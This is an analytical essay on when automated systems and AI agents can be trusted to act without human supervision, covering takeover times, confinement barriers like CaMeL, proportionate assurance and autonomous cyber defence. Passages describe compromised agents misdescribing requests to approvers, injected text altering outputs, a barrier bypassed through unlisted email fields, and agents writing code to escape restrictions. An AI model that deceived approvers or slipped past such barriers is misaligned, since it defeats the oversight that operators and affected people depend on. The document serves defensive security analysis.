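A driver who has to take over from an automated car needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites found that average takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour, the UN limit for automated lane keeping, a car travels 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 715 metres in 19.79 seconds.

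Allowing only the average time would leave many drivers short, because a minority take much longer than the rest. Giving everyone far more time wouldn't fully solve this. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the allowance is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

These times come from cases where the car asks the driver for help. An attacker who controls the car can suppress that request, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. Some of the controls may also no longer respond, as the Jeep's driver found. To show that a driver could stand in for security, a manufacturer would need trials in which drivers get no warning, and controls that work even when an attacker controls the main computer.

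### When the attacker reaches the supervisor

Approval also gives an attacker another target. Someone who steals a supervisor's password can approve a hijacked robot's requests. If the agent writes the text of its own requests, an attacker who controls it can describe a £5,000 transfer as a £50 refund. The owner of a remotely supervised car also has to protect the link between the car and its supervisor, since an attacker could replay old video of an empty road while the supervisor decides whether the car can cross safely.

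Some of this can be prevented by showing the request on a separate device, with details supplied by the software that will make the payment, and by limiting each approval to that payment. Testers can then take the supervisor's password, or control of the link, and try to get a dangerous action through. If they succeed, an attacker could do the same, however carefully the supervisor reads the requests.

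### Does confinement remove the need for assurance?

The simple model can show how much confinement changes. Let q be the chance that an intruder breaks through the limits:

**expected loss = chance of compromise × chance that nobody stops the act × (q × harm outside the limits + (1 − q) × harm inside them)**

The unsupervised delivery robot has a 4% chance of compromise and a 90% chance that nobody stops the act. If a barrier limits the harm to £1,000, but breaking through it restores the full £50,000, the barrier can fail in at most 3.6% of takeovers to keep the expected loss below £100. Without a barrier, the chance of compromise has to be below 0.22% to meet the same limit.

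So confinement lets the operator accept much weaker evidence about the robot if there is fairly strong evidence about the barrier. The robot's own security still matters, though. If the operator knows nothing about it and assumes one compromise every year, the expected loss is £900 even with a perfect barrier. The harm a compromised robot could do within its limits would have to fall to about £111 before its resistance to attack stopped mattering. A robot that carries food at walking pace might do that little harm, but few systems worth automating would.

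Relying on a barrier still makes sense when the barrier is much simpler than the system behind it. Nobody can check how a language model will respond to every possible email. CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code with explicit rules, so engineers can test each rule and could in principle prove some of its properties. CaMeL's designers named the lack of formal verification as a limitation, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since added software that checks a plan against some security rules before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) still lists machine-checked proofs as future work, and points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first request, even though the user may have copied it from text an attacker wrote.

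Simple barriers can contain simple mistakes. One defence tested in *The Same Zero* checked where an agent was sending things by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". It missed the email tool's fields because they were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". An engineer can find such a gap by listing the tool's fields, and close it by adding three names. Retraining a language model, by contrast, might stop one malicious email without showing whether it would stop the next.

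Someone also has to write and update the barrier's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this. If the policies are too strict, the interpreter will keep prompting users for permission, and its security will depend on people who may approve nearly everything.

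## Must a system be secure before it is allowed to act alone?

Barriers and human approval can reduce the security a system needs, but people disagree about whether it must meet some minimum level of security before it acts alone. Some would require proof that the system is trustworthy first, while others would require more evidence when the possible harm is greater. More pessimistic people assume that an attacker will get in, and would allow the system to do only what would be tolerable if one did. Others compare the system with whatever people use now, since attackers can target that too.

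### Trust before independence

In *Securing Autonomous Systems* (2006), a paper on military machines, Hayat, Reeve and colleagues argue that trust must come before independence. Letting a machine decide for itself means delegating authority to it, they reason, and a rational commander delegates more only to a machine that is sufficiently trustworthy. The machine has to be competent, and its commander has to be confident that nobody has turned it to a malicious purpose, because even a drone that flies perfectly can't be trusted if the enemy may control it.

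People also have less reason to trust software than staff. A company can give a clerk access to its accounts partly because company rules, colleagues and the clerk's own judgement limit what he does. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that these controls don't transfer directly to an AI agent. The agent's authority must therefore be continually justified by current evidence and conditions, and by how much risk the people affected will accept.

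For physical machines, safety is another reason to require security. Britain's National Protective Security Authority calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing", and repeats the slogan of Bloomfield and colleagues that what isn't secure isn't safe. For example, in 2017 intruders put malicious software into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which are designed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. The controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, which exposed the attack. If the intruders had succeeded, any safety argument that relied on those controllers would no longer have held.

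*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) adds that makers must build security in from the start, and that "planetary-scale autonomy must be earned". The Jeep recall supports building security in early, since the maker took two years to repair nearly all the cars it had already sold.

However, nobody can fully meet the condition. Hayat and colleagues found no scientific way to establish that a machine is free of malicious influence. They recommended testing its competence and, because they couldn't measure the other half of trust, confining it through least privilege to limit the damage if it turned out to be hostile. Hankin (2017), in *The interaction between safety and security*, also notes that not everyone accepts that safety requires security. Some engineers argue that a safe system can include insecure components if its design limits what they can affect.

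### Evidence in proportion to harm

If no system is perfectly secure, a single standard for all of them will be too strict for some and too lax for others. In *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Ross, Winstead and McEvilley (2022) therefore call for "commensurate trustworthiness", meaning that each part of a system should be as trustworthy as the worst effect of its failure requires. A matching principle applies to how rigorously each part is checked. According to Continuum GRC's *What Are NIST Principles for Trustworthy Secure Design?*, rigour includes the scope, depth and detail of the checks.

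Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the same idea to AI agents. For routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to undo, they would give an agent standing permission if, for example, it had a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, the agent would get access only when needed and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) would similarly allow independent operation for high-volume, low-risk work, but require a human authority to approve and document every increase in autonomy.

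An economic argument also supports proportionate assurance. Tomašev and colleagues observe that rigorous monitoring and assurance may make an AI agent more expensive than a person for high-consequence tasks. A company that had to pay for that assurance would then keep the person, even if no regulator prohibited the agent.

This approach fails when someone misjudges the harm. An agent that sorted bug reports for Cline gave attackers a route to the credentials for publishing the company's software. An assessor who looked only at the task would have thought it minor and asked for little evidence. Reputation can also be misleading, because an agent can improve its record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. Correctly sorting a thousand bug reports is little evidence of whether an agent should release software.

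### Assume the attacker has won

Another approach is to let a system act alone if the harm an attacker could do by controlling it would be tolerable. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reasons similarly about language models, because he thinks nobody can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes his conclusion that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

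The owner can assume that the system will be compromised, which sets the chance of compromise to 100% in the simple model of expected loss. Security evidence is so hard to interpret because the owner has to predict how clever an attacker will be, and this assumption removes the need for that prediction. Least privilege and designs such as CaMeL can often greatly reduce the possible harm, though they usually make the system less useful.

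Applied strictly, however, the rule forbids things society already accepts, such as ordinary connected cars. An attacker who controls a car's brakes can kill its occupants even with a driver aboard, as the Jeep demonstration suggested. The rule also depends on knowing the worst that could happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent able to write and run new code can create breaches its developers did not foresee. The credentials that OpenAI's agents found online are another reason to doubt estimates of the worst case.

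### Compared with what?

People who pay invoices can be fooled too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to thieves after a video call in which AI-generated fakes impersonated his colleagues. Someone deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices should therefore compare it with the staff who do the job now rather than with a perfect clerk. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* accepts that AI can be more dependable than people in some contexts.

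Waiting for better evidence has risks too. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades.

A comparison between an agent and a human clerk has to include how failures spread, because a text that fools one agent may fool every copy. Human procedures can also improve. Arup's employee might have discovered the fraud if he had called his colleagues back on numbers he already had, so it may be fairer to compare an agent with a clerk who follows a better procedure.

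### Drones that fly without a radio link

The argument for comparison is strongest when the human operator depends on a link that attackers can reach. In 2009 US forces discovered that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones. Jamming is more disruptive because it can cut off the pilot's control of the drone. In Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals heavily, some drones now use cameras and onboard software to fly the last part of an attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled test, but the difference is large.

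Hayat and colleagues had predicted the advantage two decades earlier. A drone that needs less outside help can keep operating when communications fail. It also sends fewer messages that an enemy could intercept and needs to accept fewer remote commands that an attacker could forge.

Someone who attacks only a drone's radio link can block messages, read them or send false ones. How much control this gives depends on what the drone accepts by radio. But someone who takes over the drone controls everything it does and reports. Giving the drone more independence may thus prevent attacks through the link while making a takeover more dangerous. The few messages still sent may also be the most important ones, such as a warning about newly discovered air defences.

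An owner who wants to withdraw a drone's permission also has to contact it, which is difficult when the drone is flying through jamming. Hayat and colleagues found the same conflict with security credentials, because cancelling or changing them quickly requires frequent contact with a server. The owner could give the drone a permission that expires after, say, twenty minutes, but the drone would still have to reach somewhere safe to land.

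Drones can also cope with jamming without being autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the pilot in control without a radio signal. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so it would suit few parcel deliveries, but a civilian drone can often avoid the problem by landing when it loses contact. The wartime evidence shows that independence can make an attack drone more effective, not that a delivery drone over a city would be safer without a pilot.

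### Cyber defence at machine speed

If an intruder can steal a company's files in ten minutes and an analyst needs half an hour to approve a response, the approval comes too late to prevent the theft. This is the reasoning behind Cyber Shield, a planned British system in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended against attacks in real time. In The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC says AI already lets attackers cut the time for reconnaissance and finding flaws from weeks to minutes. It expects attackers to be able to launch fully autonomous attacks soon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

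Attackers' tools have improved. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. The model still struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders, so conventional security was still useful in the first half of 2026. By December, the NCSC was calling the latest progress a "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

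Yet the NCSC's own chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out Chismon's reasons. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as contact from its malware inside the target, but a defender's program often gets no clear sign that it has helped. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, whereas a mistaken defence can take down the systems it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

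An invented example shows how both sides could be right. A company suffers two fast intrusions a year, each costing £500,000 unless someone stops it within minutes. An autonomous defender stops 80% of them, which saves an average of £800,000 a year. It also handles 10,000 alerts a year and wrongly shuts down a working system in response to one in every thousand. At £50,000 each, these ten outages cost £500,000. The company is £300,000 a year better off, but six more outages would cancel the gain, and an attacker who learned what triggers a shutdown could cause them on purpose.

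Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These criteria favour responses that a company can limit and undo.

Full automation is still some way off. Cyber Shield has no timeline, and its planned ability to fix flaws without human involvement doesn't exist yet. Martin also reports that, as of September, nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. A company that waits for autonomous defence may be neglecting ordinary repairs that would help it now.

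Buyers should also check how much a product does on its own before they reduce supervision. In a 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches gives the example of XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as fully autonomous, but the company's staff reviewed its findings before submitting them.

### Should any system be fully autonomous?

Some researchers would not accept any amount of security evidence as grounds for full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous AI agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and they find no clear benefit in giving up all of it. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code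 without limits might get around the block.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the attack wasn't real. A malfunction caused the alarm, but an attacker who could insert false readings might produce the same one.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but about AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent could write and run programs without choosing its own objectives, so it might fall under Mitchell and colleagues' ban but not this one. If it worked in a secure sandbox, arguably neither ban would cover it, because the sandbox is a predefined constraint.

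Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of full autonomy hope it will help with climate change or correct for human error, but reply that people could pursue these gains while keeping some control. A harder problem for their view is that human control may not work, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. A ban on full autonomy would let people refuse such commands, but someone still has to provide evidence that they would refuse when it mattered.

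### A news summariser and a fleet of taxis

The following table applies the four answers to two invented systems. One is an AI agent that has no private data and can only summarise published security news on a page for analysts. The other is a fleet of driverless taxis that share software.

| Answer | News summariser | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust first | No, on a strict reading, because nobody can prove that it will ignore planted text | Not until the company shows that attackers can't take control |
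| Proportion | Yes, after a few basic tests | Only after skilled teams have attacked the cars, servers and control room |
| Assume compromise | Yes, because the worst result is a misleading page | No, unless separate hardware keeps a hijacked car from doing serious harm |
| Comparison | Yes, if analysts miss less with it than without it | Yes, if it saves more lives than attacks are likely to cost |

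The summariser is a problem for the view that a system must be trusted before it can act alone, since banning it would protect almost nobody. But an attacker could still plant text that makes it leave out a warning about his own malware, so analysts would need to look at some of the original reports.

Suppose human-driven taxis kill ten people a year in a city, driverless taxis would kill six, and an attack on the whole driverless fleet would kill 200. Ignoring attacks on human-driven taxis, the driverless fleet saves lives on average if the chance of such an attack is below 4 ÷ 200, or 2% a year. By the rule of three, the company would need about 150 years without an attack to show this with 95% confidence from the fleet's record alone, even if attackers never improved.

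The effect of a delay depends on what the company would do with the time. If the chance of an attack is 1.5% a year, the expected number of deaths with the driverless fleet is nine a year (six from crashes and three from attacks), and each year of delay means one more death. Suppose another year of security work would reduce the chance of an attack to 0.5% and the expected deaths to seven a year. The best outcome is for the city to allow the taxis now and the company to do the work anyway. But if the company would stop the work once it had its permit, allowing the taxis now instead of waiting a year would save one life in the first year and lose two in every later year.

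### Secure against whom?

None of this makes sense if "secure" means safe from every attacker in every circumstance. As in the delivery robot's assurance case, the claim has to name an attacker. It also has to name a harm, since a robot may keep its door codes secret while anyone with a jammer can stop it moving. Older NIST guidance, reproduced in *Assurance and trustworthiness*, calls a system trustworthy if people believe it can operate within a defined risk tolerance despite the attacks they expect. This makes security a claim with blanks to fill in:

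**in setting S, an attacker no stronger than A can't cause harm worse than C**

A mathematical proof of security still depends on assumptions that it doesn't verify. Engineers may be able to prove that a program never accepts an unsigned command, however clever the attacker, but the proof holds only if the signing key is still secret and the hardware works as described.

The four answers seem closer once their supporters specify which attacker they have in mind and how much harm they would accept. Those who want trust established first assume a strong attacker and treat any takeover as unacceptable harm. Those who favor proportionate security assume a weaker attacker where less is at stake. Those who assume compromise suppose the attacker already controls the system and ask whether the resulting harm would be tolerable. Those who compare the system with the present arrangement use that arrangement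 to set the limit on harm, and also ask how likely the harm is. A law that only required autonomous systems to be "secure" would leave these choices to whoever applied it.

### What the disagreement comes down to

Part of the dispute is about measurement. Tests can't show that an adaptive attacker will fail, but they can show that a system is insecure. Finding one key shared across a fleet, for example, is enough to fail the whole fleet. A regulator can therefore refuse systems with known weaknesses without claiming that those it admits are secure. Comparison needs the most precise measurement, even though it sounds like the most relaxed approach, because the taxi decision depends on whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 3%. An owner who assumes the system will be compromised can ignore that number, but has to know how well the barriers would limit the damage.

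People also disagree about whether a system's potential harm can be limited. Limiting it is fairly easy for a light robot that can't go faster than walking pace. It is much harder for an agent with internet access, and for any fleet, since a harm that is tolerable once may be intolerable if it is quickly repeated a thousand times. Someone who thinks the limit will hold can accept an insecure system, but anyone who doubts it will want either better evidence about the system itself or a person in control.

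Even if a company's figures show that its driverless taxis save lives overall, the pedestrians they endanger haven't agreed to the risk. Making the company pay for any damage would help, provided that victims can find out who was responsible. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A database error exposed 1.5 million access tokens. A stranger with such a token could act as someone else's agent, and the victim would have to work out who was responsible.

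But refusing permission also puts people at risk. The passengers and pedestrians whom human drivers will kill next year haven't agreed to that risk either, and they can't sue a regulator for keeping a safer car off the road.
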